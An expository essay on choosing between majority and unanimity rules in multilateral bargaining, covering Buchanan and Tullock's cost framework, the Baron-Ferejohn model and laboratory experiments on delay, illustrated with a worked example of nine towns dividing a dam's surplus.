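# Majority or unanimity: choosing a decision rule for bargaining among many parties

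## What a voting rule decides, and the two costs it trades off

A decision rule, or voting rule, sets how many members of a group must approve a proposal before it binds all of them. Parliaments, treaty organisations, company boards and the owners of flats in one building all need such a rule, but they do not all choose the same one. The governments of the European Union decide some categories of legislation unanimously and others by a qualified majority, and the Treaty of Lisbon widened the use of qualified majorities. According to Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, a principal argument for the change was that unanimity is inefficient and that a qualified majority encourages compromise. The strength of that argument depends on what the members are deciding and on what an outvoted member stands to lose.

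Suppose nine towns share a river and can build one dam on it. The dam would bring in 90 units of money more than it costs, and the towns must divide this surplus. If they never agree, there is no dam, and each town keeps what it has now, its disagreement payoff. One town, the proposer, puts forward a plan that names the site and each town's share. The other eight, the responders, vote on it, and the proposer votes for its own plan.

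The rule is usually written as q of n, where n is the number of members and q is the number who must vote yes. With nine members, five of nine is a simple majority, six, seven or eight of nine is a supermajority, and nine of nine is unanimity. In theory q could be less than five, but then two separate groups of towns could pass contradictory plans.

An outvoted town may suffer exclusion or expropriation. Exclusion means that the plan shares the surplus among other towns and leaves this one with only what it already had. Expropriation means that the plan leaves the town worse off than before the vote, for example by flooding its fields without payment. Under unanimity, a town can prevent either by voting no. But it can also vote against a plan that would benefit it, hoping for a larger share. A member that does this is called a holdout.

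### The cheapest rule

The standard way of thinking about this choice comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* starts with one person who must pick a rule for a long run of future votes. He doesn't know which side of each vote he will be on, but he expects to win some and lose some. Buchanan and Tullock argued that he should weigh two costs.

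External costs are the harm a member may suffer from other people's decisions. They are highest when q is 1, because any single member can then commit the whole group. The book's example is a city where any resident may order repairs to his own street and the property tax covers the bill. Among the towns, suppose one can order works that cost 9 units, shared equally, and are worth 3 to that town. It pays 1 for a benefit of 3, so it orders them, and the group is 6 units poorer. Each additional signature required stops some of these decisions, so external costs fall as q rises. They reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly votes to be harmed.

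Decision costs are the time and effort that members spend on reaching agreement, and they rise with q, though not evenly. If five votes out of nine are enough and one town demands too much for its vote, the others can turn to a different town. They can't do this under a rule close to unanimity, because they need nearly every town's consent, so each town can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock thought that decision costs might approach infinity in a sizable group if they included the bargains that members never strike.

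*The Costs of Decision-Making* argues that the difficulty of reaching agreement depends less on how many signatures are needed than on how many parties could replace a holdout. Five towns that must all agree need five signatures. Nine towns deciding by simple majority also need five, but if one town holds out, four others could take its place, so agreement is easier to reach.

The person choosing a rule adds the two costs and picks the q with the lowest sum. The figures below are invented to show the method, and give the expected costs to one member of a group of nine.

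| q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External costs | 60 | 50 | 41 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Decision costs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| Sum | 60 | 51 | 43 | 37 | 32 | 28 | **27** | 30 | 50 |

Requiring seven of nine votes gives the lowest total cost in the table, 27. Neither the table nor Buchanan and Tullock's general argument gives special status to five votes, a simple majority. They saw simple majority as one possible rule among many, and 51 per cent of the voters did not seem to them much preferable to 49.

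Which rule has the lowest total cost depends on the stakes. If every external cost in the table were five times as large, as it might be where a vote can take away a member's land or legal rights, unanimity would have the lowest total, at 50 compared with 54 for eight of nine. If every external cost were a third as large, simple majority would have the lowest total, at a little under 15. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should normally use different rules for different kinds of decisions, with something close to unanimity where property is at risk.

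A group can also choose not to decide things together. Suppose that letting each town use the river as it likes costs each town 35. Deciding together is then better only if q is from five to eight. The cost per town is 37 when four of the nine must agree and 50 under unanimity, so under either rule the towns would do better to act separately.

This argument depends heavily on the chooser not knowing how often it will be outvoted. A town that knows the other eight will always outvote it has no reason to average over wins and losses, so it will want a veto. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society split by class, race or religion into predictable coalitions, one of which already has the upper hand. They also faced a regress, because members need a rule for choosing the voting rule, and another rule for choosing that one. They set this problem aside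 by assuming unanimity at the first, constitutional stage. They expected agreement to be easier there, much as players can agree on the rules of a game before they know who will profit from them.

The rising curve of decision costs also rests partly on a guess about behaviour. Some of the rise is arithmetic. If each of eight responders independently accepts a plan with probability 0.9, all eight accept it 43 per cent of the time, while at least four, enough for a majority together with the proposer, accept it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the probability of acceptance may change with the rule. Miller and Vanberg point out that a member might be more willing to accept under unanimity, to avoid being the one who blocks the plan. Buchanan and Tullock expected the opposite, that a veto makes people tougher, and in Miller and Vanberg's experiment individuals did reject offers more often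 under unanimity.

### Two votes, and Guttman's objection

In a first vote, five of the nine towns back a plan to raise the water level, so it passes under simple majority. Each of the five gains 2 units from better navigation, and each of the other four loses 5 to flooding. The winners gain 10 units in total and the losers lose 20, a net loss of 10. Someone who does not know which town they will live in should expect to lose about 1.1 units.

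In a second vote, the towns decide whether to build a treatment plant that would clean the river. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012) use this case in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* to show how a majority can impose the plant's noise and smell on the people who live beside it. Suppose eight towns gain 3 units each and the ninth, next to the plant, loses 1, for a net gain of 23 units. Under unanimity, the ninth town votes no and blocks the plant.

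Neither plan is a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Under unanimity only Pareto improvements pass, as long as members vote in their own interest. That is good in the first vote and bad in the second. The economist Joel Guttman based his objection to Buchanan and Tullock on cases like the second. As Miller and Vanberg summarise Guttman's *Unanimity and majority rule* (1998), a person with an equal chance of being any member, and no special dislike of risk, would want every project that adds to the total to go ahead. His expected gain from the treatment plant is 23 divided by 9, or about 2.6 units, which unanimity denies him to prevent a loss of 1.

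Buchanan responded in the same issue, in *Agreement and efficiency*, and Kenneth Arrow contributed a note. Miller and Vanberg also reply briefly. They agree with Guttman that the person would want the project, but argue that if a project adds to the total, its winners gain more than its losers lose, so everyone could accept some version of it with compensation. If each of the eight towns pays the ninth a quarter of a unit, the eight gain 2.75 each, the ninth gains 1, and all nine can vote yes.

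The idea goes back to Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 book. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they described a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. A tax on the residents who want clean air can pay for the factory's filter, and both sides can consent. They went so far as to claim that if no such scheme could win everyone's consent, even ignoring the costs of organising it, the harm was only apparent.

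The reply correctly shows that an acceptable plan exists, but it makes two assumptions about reaching one. The first is that payments are possible. Some groups have no money to pay with or no way to enforce a promise of payment, and some losses have no price that the loser would accept. The second is that bargaining over the payment adds no decision costs. The ninth town loses only 1, but its signature is worth 24 to the other eight. Any payment between 1 and 24 leaves the eight no worse off as a group and the ninth no worse off, so the ninth has little reason to settle for 2. The other eight also have vetoes, and each would rather its neighbours paid. A yes-or-no decision about a plant has become a dispute over how to divide 23 units, which is exactly where Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise. Miller and Vanberg make the same point about efficient projects in general.

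Free bargaining would let majority rule block the harmful plan, just as it lets unanimity pass the useful one. In the first vote, the four towns facing a flood could pay one of the five winners 3 units to change sides. That town would prefer 3 to the 2 it was promised, and the four would each pay 0.75 instead of losing 5. The remaining winners could not outbid them, because the plan would cost the four towns 20 in total and gain the five winners only 10. *The Disunity of Unanimity* states the general result: where members can pay one another and deals cost nothing, the voting rule makes no difference to the final outcome. Where deals are costly, a measure may fail under unanimity even though every member favours it in principle. The compensation reply therefore does not favour unanimity in particular, and Guttman's objection still holds wherever payments are impossible or deals are costly.

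Some laboratory evidence also suggests that the outcomes groups reach under unanimity are not necessarily better than those they reach under majority rule. Glassmann and Sauermann had groups play a public goods game, in which members decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits all of them, and found that majority rule can produce more welfare than unanimity. In *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) found that groups under majority rule were quicker to reach a position from which no further Pareto improvement was possible, and strayed from it at the same rate as groups under unanimity. These experiments show that moving from majority to unanimity can add to the delay without improving the result, though neither shows that majority rule is better in general.

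### Yes-or-no questions and divisions

For one class of problems, simple majority has a stronger defence than Buchanan and Tullock allowed. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how many members must agree before a policy binds the community. He concluded that simple majority gives a member the best chance of the group deciding as he would have wished. Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

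For example, suppose each of the nine towns is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under simple majority, a given town gets its way when at least four of the other eight agree with it, which happens about 64 per cent of the time. If seven of the nine must approve, the figure falls to about 55 per cent. Under unanimity it is barely above 50 per cent, because a town can always block a proposal it opposes but almost never gets all eight others to support one it favours.

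The assumptions are strict. There are two options, and the set-up favours neither. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes Rae's model as one in which a member's stake is either positive or negative and the members' positions are symmetric, so nobody cares far more than anybody else. Once gains and losses differ in size, the best threshold changes. If every plan before the nine towns gave each supporter a gain of 2 and each opponent a loss of 5, a plan would produce a net gain only with at least seven supporters, so the right rule would be seven of nine. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, also show that when members' preferences are correlated, another rule is sometimes better than majority rule for every member.

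Dividing a surplus violates these assumptions. There are countless options instead of two, and each town most prefers the one that gives it everything. A town's support for a plan isn't random, because the proposer chooses which towns the plan will please. Buchanan and Tullock worked through a small case in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, with three members who vote by majority rule on how to split a fixed grant for road repairs. In each solution, two members take half each and the third gets nothing.

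The same can happen to the 90 units from the dam. Five towns are a minimum winning coalition, a group with just enough members to pass a plan, and they can take 18 units each and leave the other four with nothing. The four are no worse off than before the vote, and for that reason Miller and Vanberg say that nobody in their own bargaining game can impose an external cost on anyone. But each of the four gets 10 units less than under an equal split, and Miller and Vanberg count that loss as an opportunity cost of majority rule.

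The five need not share equally either. The share a responder will accept depends on its continuation value, the amount it expects to get if the present plan fails and bargaining goes on. Delay reduces that amount. If a tenth of the surplus disappears with every failed round, the 90 units shrink to 81 and then to 72.9, and the discount factor, written δ, is 0.9. A proposer who knows these numbers can work out the smallest share each responder would accept, and the decision rule determines how many votes it needs.

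## Who gets what under each rule when the gain is fixed

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, turned this calculation into a game, and much of the later work on bargaining in groups starts from it. Their members voted by simple majority, but the game works for any q. In each round of the dam example, a lottery picks one of the nine towns to propose, each with a one-in-nine chance. The proposer announces how it would divide the whole surplus, and no share can be negative. All nine towns then vote. If at least q say yes, each town receives its share and the game ends. If fewer say yes, only the fraction δ of the surplus remains, and a new lottery picks the next proposer, which may be the same town again.

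There is no deadline. The towns vote on each proposal without amending it, which political scientists call a closed rule. A town also cannot bind itself in advance, so a neighbour can rely on its promise of support next time only if keeping the promise will still be in the town's interest.

### What a vote costs

The reasoning is easiest to follow with only two rounds. If the second-round proposal fails, the towns get no dam, so a responder gains nothing by voting no and the proposer can keep all 81 remaining units. Before the second lottery, each town has a one-in-nine chance of being that proposer, so the second round is worth 9 units to each. A responder in the first round will therefore accept 9 units and refuse anything less. Under simple majority, the first proposer needs four votes besides its own, so it gives 9 units to each of four towns, gives nothing to the other four and keeps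 54.

Because the bargaining has no last round, Baron and Ferejohn could not solve it by reasoning backward from the end, so they looked for a stationary equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a stationary equilibrium, members also act the same way whenever the situation is the same, whatever happened before. The usual version is also symmetric, so all members follow the same plan and a proposer chooses its partners at random.

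Call the surplus at the start of a round 1. If the first offer passes and gives away the whole surplus, the n members' expected shares add up to 1, and because the members are in identical positions, each expects 1/n. If the offer fails, the surplus shrinks to δ before the next lottery, so a responder's continuation value is δ/n. A responder accepts that amount or more. (The model assumes that a member who is indifferent votes yes.) The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own, pays δ/n for each of them, gives the remaining n − q members nothing, and keeps

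1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

Two checks confirm that this is an equilibrium. The proposer must not prefer to see its offer fail, which would leave it with δ/n like everyone else. It does not, because q payments of δ/n come to at most δ, which is less than 1. The expected share must also really be 1/n. A member proposes with probability 1/n and is one of the paid responders with probability (q − 1)/n, so it expects

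(1/n) × [1 − (q − 1)δ/n] + [(q − 1)/n] × (δ/n) = 1/n.

Miller and Vanberg derive the shares for their three-player experiment in the same way. Under every rule the first offer passes, and the proposer and its paid partners form a minimum winning coalition. With nine members and a discount factor of 0.9, a vote costs 0.1 of the surplus, and the shares are these:

| Rule | Proposer keeps | Paid responders | Members with nothing | Standard deviation of a member's share |
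|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.6 | four, with 0.1 each | four | 0.18 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4 | six, with 0.1 each | two | 0.11 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.2 | eight, with 0.1 each | none | 0.03 |

In every row, the proposer gives each responder in the coalition a tenth of the surplus. Each additional required vote therefore moves a tenth from the proposer to a member who would otherwise get nothing, and the shares of the responders already in the coalition don't change.

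Unanimity therefore prevents exclusion, but it does not guarantee anything close to an equal division. The division depends on how much of the surplus is lost when a round fails. If half disappears each time instead of a tenth, the proposer has to offer a town only 5 units for its vote on the dam, and it keeps 50 of the 90 units even under unanimity. Under simple majority it keeps 70. As δ approaches 1, the proposer's advantage under unanimity disappears and every town gets close to 10 units. Under simple majority the proposer still keeps about 50, because it doesn't need the excluded towns' votes, however patient they are.

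### The same average with a different risk

Since each member expects 1/9 of the surplus under every rule, a member who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one rule to another. The rules differ in how far a member's actual share is likely to fall from that average. For the dam, the average is 10 units per town. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 16 units under simple majority, 10 when seven of nine must agree, and 3 under unanimity. For simple majority, the squares of the nine possible shares average (0.36 + 4 × 0.01)/9, or 0.0444. Subtracting the square of 1/9, or 0.0123, leaves 0.0321. Its square root is 0.18, and 0.18 of 90 units is about 16.

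A risk-averse member would choose unanimity here. Suppose a town values money at its square root, so that four times as much money is only twice as good. Before the lottery, the town would accept a guaranteed 4.6 units in place of its uncertain share under simple majority. It would require 7.1 units under seven of nine and 9.8 under unanimity, which is almost its average share.

This comparison understates the difference if all nine towns dislike risk, because a town that fears being left out next time will sell its vote for less now. If each town values money at its square root, the price of a vote under simple majority falls from 9 units to about 2.6, and the proposer keeps 79. Before the lottery, the prospect is then worth only 2.9 units to each town. Under unanimity no town can be left out, so the price falls only from 9 units to 8.8, and the prospect is still worth about 9.8.

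### When the majority can take what others have

So far, an outvoted town could be denied a share of the gain but could not lose what it already had. Now suppose that nine members each hold 1 unit and that a project would add 9 units, with a tenth of that gain lost after each failed round.

If the rules protect the members' holdings, the majority can divide only the 9 new units. A proposer must offer 0.9 × 9/9, or 0.9 units, for each vote it needs. Under simple majority, it gives four responders a total of 3.6 units and keeps 5.4 of the gain. With its own holding of 1 unit, it ends with 6.4. Each of the four responders ends with 1.9, and each of the four excluded members still has 1.

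If the majority can also take holdings, there are 18 units to divide. After a failed round, the gain falls to 8.1 units but the nine holdings are intact, leaving 17.1 units, or 1.9 per member. A responder therefore accepts a final total of 1.9. The proposer gives four responders a total of 7.6 units and keeps 10.4. The four excluded members end with nothing, each losing the unit it started with.

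Each paid responder ends with 1.9 in both cases, so the proposer gets all of the extra 4 units, one from each excluded member. Under unanimity, every member has a veto, so the proposer ends with 2.8 and everyone else with 1.9 whether or not the rules allow taking.

If a majority can take members' holdings, a proposer can gain even from a project that adds nothing. The proposer could win four partners' votes by leaving each with the 1 unit they already hold, and expropriate the other four members to end up with 5 of the 9 existing units. A member choosing a rule should therefore find out what a majority will be able to take before comparing thresholds. Protecting holdings removes this danger under any rule, but it doesn't prevent exclusion from new gains.

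Majority rule can leave even the members of the winning coalition worse off than if talks had broken down. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) changes the game so that a failed proposal leaves the surplus intact but may end bargaining. Bargaining continues with probability δ, and otherwise it ends for good and each member receives its disagreement payoff. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled here to whole numbers, three members would get 9 units each if talks broke down, or 27 in total, while any agreement gives them only 15 to share. With δ = 1/2, there is an equilibrium under majority rule in which the proposer keeps 8, a randomly chosen partner gets 7, and the third member gets nothing, so all three receive less than the 9 they would have had after a breakdown.

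The partner accepts 7 because refusing would also give it 7 on average. If it refused, talks would break down half the time and it would get 9. The other half, a new round would start, in which it might propose, be the partner or be left out, for an average of 5. Each member accepts because it fears that a coalition might form without it. The same game has a second equilibrium in which the members never agree, and all of them would be better off there. Under unanimity, members agree only when the total to divide is at least the sum of their disagreement payoffs, so they cannot reach an agreement that leaves them all worse off.

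### Why a strong fallback can hurt

The members in these examples all had the same disagreement payoff. In practice, some members lose much less than others when talks fail. Miller and colleagues give the example of creditors negotiating a plan to reorganise a bankrupt American company. If they fail, a court may have the company liquidated, and the law then requires some creditors to be paid before others. A creditor who is paid early may lose little, while one who is paid last may get nothing.

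Whether a high payoff if talks break down is an advantage depends on the decision rule. Suppose three players can divide 100 tokens. If talks break down, players 1 and 2 get nothing and player 3 gets 60. After each failed proposal, talks continue with probability 2/3.

Under unanimity, agreement creates 40 tokens more than breakdown does, and in equilibrium each player expects a third of that gain, about 13.3, on top of its disagreement payoff. So players 1 and 2 expect 13.3 each, and player 3 expects 73.3. As a responder, player 3 won't vote for less than 68.9, which is two thirds of 73.3 plus one third of 60. The others have to offer it that much because nothing passes without its vote. Players 1 and 2 will accept 8.9 each as responders.

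Under majority rule a proposer needs only one other vote, so it makes an offer to whichever player will accept the least. In equilibrium, when player 1 or player 2 proposes, it offers the other 25 and keeps 75. When player 3 proposes, it offers 25 to one of them and also keeps 75. Player 3 never receives an offer, so it gets 75 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 25. The least it would accept is two thirds of 25 plus one third of 60, or 36.7. Players 1 and 2 would each accept 25, so they keep choosing each other, and each gets 37.5 on average.

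With the same disagreement payoff of 60, player 3 can expect 73.3 under unanimity and 25 under majority rule. Under majority rule, it would be better off if talks collapsed, but it can't cause that with one vote. Miller and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any threshold below unanimity. A higher disagreement payoff never lowers the amount a member must be offered for its vote and never raises its chance of being in the coalition. When the first offer passes, the member with the highest disagreement payoff never has the highest expected payoff.

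Patience has a similar effect, according to earlier results that Miller and colleagues cite. Under unanimity, a member who loses less from delay expects to get more, but under majority rule that member can expect less if members are patient enough. The decision rule may also affect whom people send to negotiate. In a model by Harstad (2010), which Miller and colleagues summarise, districts elect the representatives who bargain for them. If the required majority is large, voters tend to pick someone attached to the status quo, who will hold out for a better deal. If it is small, they prefer someone eager for the project, who is more likely to be included in the coalition.

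A strong fallback hurts a party under majority rule only if an agreement replaces the fallback. This is true of the creditors, who cannot collect both a share of the reorganised company and a payment from its liquidation, but not of a town with a good income from its existing mill, if the mill keeps working after the dam is built. In the three-player example, if player 3 kept its 60 tokens whatever the group decided, the group would divide only the other 40. A proposer would then have to offer the same 8.9 tokens for any player's vote, and the others would have no reason to avoid player 3.

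### What happened in the laboratory

Miller and colleagues tested these predictions on 240 undergraduates at the University of the Basque Country in Bilbao. They ran ten sessions of 24 students, five under majority rule and five under unanimity. The students played in groups of three and divided 100 tokens, each worth 0.30 euros. After a failed vote, talks had a two-in-three chance of continuing, decided by a virtual die.

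Each student played 30 games in three blocks of ten, with new partners for each game. In one block every player had a disagreement payoff of 20. In another the payoffs were 0, 20 and 40, and in the third they were 0, 0 and 60. The three payoffs always added up to 60, so agreement always created a gain of 40 tokens. All three players knew one another's disagreement payoffs. The order of the blocks differed between sessions. The students received their earnings from one randomly chosen game, plus three euros for taking part.

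The table gives the players' average payoffs for the two unequal blocks, in the same order as their disagreement payoffs.

| Disagreement payoffs | Rule | Predicted averages | Observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 20, 40 | unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 0, 60 | majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |
| 0, 0, 60 | unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |

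Under unanimity, players' earnings followed the predicted order. The player with the highest disagreement payoff earned the most in all ten separate pools of students who played under that rule. But that player earned less than the theory predicts. With a disagreement payoff of 60, the player averaged 58.7, slightly less than if every negotiation had broken down. Proposers often offered such players less than 60, and some of these players accepted 50 or even 40.

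Under majority rule, the theory did well at predicting who would be left out and less well at predicting how much they would lose. When the two responders had different disagreement payoffs, 57 per cent of proposals gave tokens only to the one with the lower payoff, rising to 71 per cent in the last ten games. Of the proposals that gave tokens to just one responder, 85 per cent chose the one with the lower payoff. But the excluded type of player had a statistically significant disadvantage only in the 0, 0, 60 block, where it was less than five tokens. Proposers split the tokens more evenly than predicted, and about a third of them offered something to both responders.

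The experiment therefore supports the claims that a strong fallback helps a member under unanimity and makes it a less attractive partner under majority rule. It gives much weaker support to the claim that majority rule leaves such a member poorer than the rest. The students also couldn't talk, and a random draw decided who proposed, so the experiment provides little evidence about a strong member who can approach others before the vote and offer its support for a small share of the gain.

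### Other equilibria, and a model without delay

These predictions all assume that members ignore the past. When the surplus is fixed, this assumption determines a unique expected payoff for each member. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, credits the proof for any q to Eraslan (2002), who allowed members to differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. Evdokimov's own examples with more than one set of stationary payoffs rely on a surplus that depends on who joins the coalition, as in a joint venture where some partners contribute more than others.

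If members can reward and punish past behaviour, the division is no longer certain. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) give the original result for simple majority, which is that an equilibrium can support any division if there are n ≥ 5 members and the discount factor is between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1. For nine members the lower limit is 11/16, about 0.69, so a discount factor of 0.9 is well inside the range.

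Suppose the towns expect everyone to propose an equal split of 10 units each. A greedy proposer tries the stationary plan instead, with 54 units for itself and 9 for each of four partners. The four towns that would get nothing and one of the partners vote no, because everyone now expects the next proposer to divide the remaining 81 units among those five, 16.2 each, and to leave the greedy proposer with nothing. A town that should propose this punishment but proposes something else becomes the next target. Knowing this, the first proposer offers the equal split. The same threats could also support a division that gives one town everything.

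Under unanimity, the incentive is a reward for refusing. Suppose all nine towns expect an equal split, but a proposer offers at least one of the eight responders less than 10 units. A town offered less than that votes no, and everyone then expects it to receive all 81 remaining units in the next round. The others accept that division because each believes that refusing would only bring the same offer again, from a smaller surplus. Evdokimov cites Sutton (1986) and Baron and Ferejohn for examples of multiple equilibria under the two rules.

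Such equilibria are open to doubt. They require members to know who proposed what and how the group meant to respond, which is difficult where membership changes. Also, according to the class notes, a threat is only weakly credible if the members who must carry it out are indifferent about doing so. However, limiting the number of rounds still leaves several equilibria, as Miller and Vanberg (2014) note in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*.

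The problem also arises only when the parties are dividing something. Cho and Duggan (2003) studied the same kind of bargaining over a policy that varies along one dimension, such as the height of a dam. They found that as members become very patient, the proposals that can pass converge on the median voter's preferred position, even if members remember everything.

The stationary prediction is a sensible starting point for a one-off division among parties who won't meet again. It is a poor guide to a group with a long shared history, where custom or fear of retaliation may lead a majority to accept an equal split. Experiments by Agranov and Tergiman suggest the same. When the same people bargained repeatedly, the standard assumptions predicted some aspects of their behaviour if proposers were chosen at random, but failed to predict the outcomes if the power to propose depended on the players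 themselves.

The stationary equilibrium has another limitation that matters more for choosing a rule. It predicts that the first offer passes under every rule from simple majority to unanimity, because the proposer knows the smallest share each responder will accept and can always offer it. Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs are therefore zero at every threshold, so there are none to weigh against the case for unanimity as the safer rule.

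That prediction depends partly on the ban on amendments. Under an open rule, a second member may propose an alternative before the vote. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) expected some delay under this rule, but Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, find that delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than they predicted. Even under the closed rule, the students in Bilbao rejected many first offers, and did so much more often when all three had to agree.

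## How often human groups fail to agree under each rule

The stationary equilibrium predicts no failed votes, so evidence about delay has to come from watching people bargain. Miller and Vanberg measured delay in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013) by having 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. The money shrank by a tenth after each failed round (δ = 0.9). Half the students played under majority rule, where two of the three had to agree, and half under unanimity. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners and was paid the earnings from one randomly chosen game, plus £4 for turning up.

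All three students wrote a proposal and voted on each one before the computer picked the proposal that counted. This gave the experimenters three times as many proposals to study as naming one proposer first would have, without changing the equilibrium. Many failed proposals therefore had no effect, because the computer had picked a different one. Only 13 per cent of groups went on to a second round, so Miller and Vanberg analysed first-round proposals alone.

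These proposals passed 87 per cent of the time under majority rule and 70 per cent of the time under unanimity. Neither rate changed with practice over the 15 games. The gap between the rules is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test treats every vote as independent of the others, which Miller and Vanberg warn may overstate the significance.

The two rules led to very different proposals. Under unanimity, 99 per cent of proposers asked for between 31 and 40 per cent of the money, so almost all proposed a nearly equal split. Under majority rule, about half of the students' proposals in the first game were three-way equal splits and only one in five left somebody with nothing, but over the last ten games 78 per cent left somebody with nothing. Proposers offered the partner they kept 42 per cent on average, more than the 30 per cent needed in equilibrium.

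### Counting votes and changing votes

Bargaining fails more often under unanimity partly because a proposer needs two votes besides their own instead of one. But the students were also more likely to reject offers of 31 per cent of the money or less under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg found that when offers were at the predicted level of 30 or 31 per cent, students rejected 48 per cent of them under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. Below that level, they rejected 92 per cent under majority rule and all of them under unanimity. They accepted about 90 per cent of offers above 31 per cent under either rule.

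Suppose a proposer offers exactly the predicted share to each responder whose vote it needs, and responders decide independently. Under majority rule the proposer needs one vote and gets it 52 per cent of the time. Under unanimity it needs two. If responders were just as willing to accept as under majority rule, both would say yes 27 per cent of the time. In fact each accepts only 36 per cent of the time, so both say yes 13 per cent of the time. The need for a second vote therefore accounts for the fall from 52 to 27 per cent, and responders' lower willingness to accept accounts for the fall from 27 to 13. Most proposers under unanimity offered more than the predicted share, which is why 70 per cent of their proposals passed.

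A group might use how its members voted under majority rule to estimate how often it would fail to agree under unanimity. If members become harder to please once each has a veto, that estimate will be too low.

Miller and Vanberg think the students were responding to the risk of exclusion, which makes refusing an offer dangerous only under majority rule. The experiment produced only 22 cases that could test this, in which a student voted against a proposal under unanimity and the computer then picked that proposal. The refused offers averaged 28 per cent, and in the next round the same students received offers averaging 32 per cent. But only £18 was left to divide, so the average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76. If the second offer passed, refusing the first gained the student an average of 16 pence and cost the other two £2.16 between them.

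### Larger groups

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise with the size of the group. They also expected a move towards unanimity to raise these costs more in a large group than in a small one, which would make unanimity suitable mainly for small groups. Miller and Vanberg tested both ideas with 101 Oxford students in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50. This time half the money disappeared after each failed round.

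| First-round proposals that passed | Majority | Unanimity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Groups of seven | 75% | 67% | 8 points |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, but the gap between the rules was, if anything, narrower in groups of seven.

These figures rest on eight sessions, two for each combination of size and rule. Students in the same session meet repeatedly in different groups and learn from one another, so the 1,515 proposals are not independent. When Miller and Vanberg ignored this, the effect of unanimity was significant at the 1 per cent level. When they clustered the data by session to account for it, the margin of error more than doubled, and the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The effect of group size held up. This experiment's evidence on unanimity is therefore suggestive, and the 2013 experiment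 strengthens it by giving the same result with a different discount factor.

The gap between the two rules would have been much wider in groups of seven if responders had voted as they did in groups of three. Under unanimity, responders in groups of three voted yes 84 per cent of the time. Six responders voting independently at that rate would all say yes only 35 per cent of the time. In groups of seven under the same rule, responders voted yes 91 per cent of the time, and two thirds of proposals passed. They also accepted 75 per cent of offers below an equal share, compared with 57 per cent in groups of three. Miller and Vanberg had expected responders in larger groups to refuse more often, because each is less likely to cast the deciding vote and so risks less by voting no.

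Proposers were greedier in large groups. Under majority rule, the average proposer asked for 1.21 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.75 times in groups of seven. Under unanimity, the figures were 1.07 and 1.28. This helps explain why large groups failed more often even under majority rule, where the number of votes needed might have favoured them. Some proposers seem to have guarded against failure. In groups of seven under majority rule, one in ten proposals gave shares to five members, one more than necessary, so the proposal could still pass if one of them unexpectedly voted no.

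The second experiment also weakens the claim that a veto makes individuals tougher. After accounting for what each voter was offered, Miller and Vanberg found no general tendency to reject more under unanimity. In groups of three, students accepted 54 per cent of offers below a third under majority rule and 57 per cent under unanimity. A difference appears only when offers are measured against an equal share within the smallest winning coalition, which is a half under majority rule and a third under unanimity. Students accepted 74 per cent of positive offers below that share under majority rule and 57 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg read this as confirming their earlier result for small groups, but it compares offers of up to a half with offers of up to a third. There is better evidence that proposals fail more often under unanimity than there is for any explanation of why they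 do.

The majority-rule results are typical. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed data from all experiments through 2018 that used Baron and Ferejohn's game with majority rule. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common kind, proposers asked for more than they offered, and most agreements came without delay. Their analysis doesn't cover unanimity, so no comparable analysis supports the failure rates for that rule.

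### What the failures cost

A failed vote matters only as much as the surplus it destroys. Suppose every round passes with the same probability p. The group then keeps the whole surplus with probability p, a fraction δ of it with probability (1 − p)p, a fraction δ² with probability (1 − p)²p, and so on. Added up, the expected fraction it keeps is

p / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

For the 2013 experiment, this gives 0.87/(1 − 0.9 × 0.13), or 98.5 per cent, under majority rule and 0.70/(1 − 0.9 × 0.30), or 95.9 per cent, under unanimity. These are not measurements. They are arithmetic on the assumption that later rounds fail as often as the first, and too few groups in the experiment reached a second round to test it. The same calculation for both experiments gives:

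| Group | Lost per failed round | Kept under majority | Kept under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members (2013) | 10% | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| Three members (group-size experiment) | 50% | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| Seven members (group-size experiment) | 50% | 85.7% | 80.2% |

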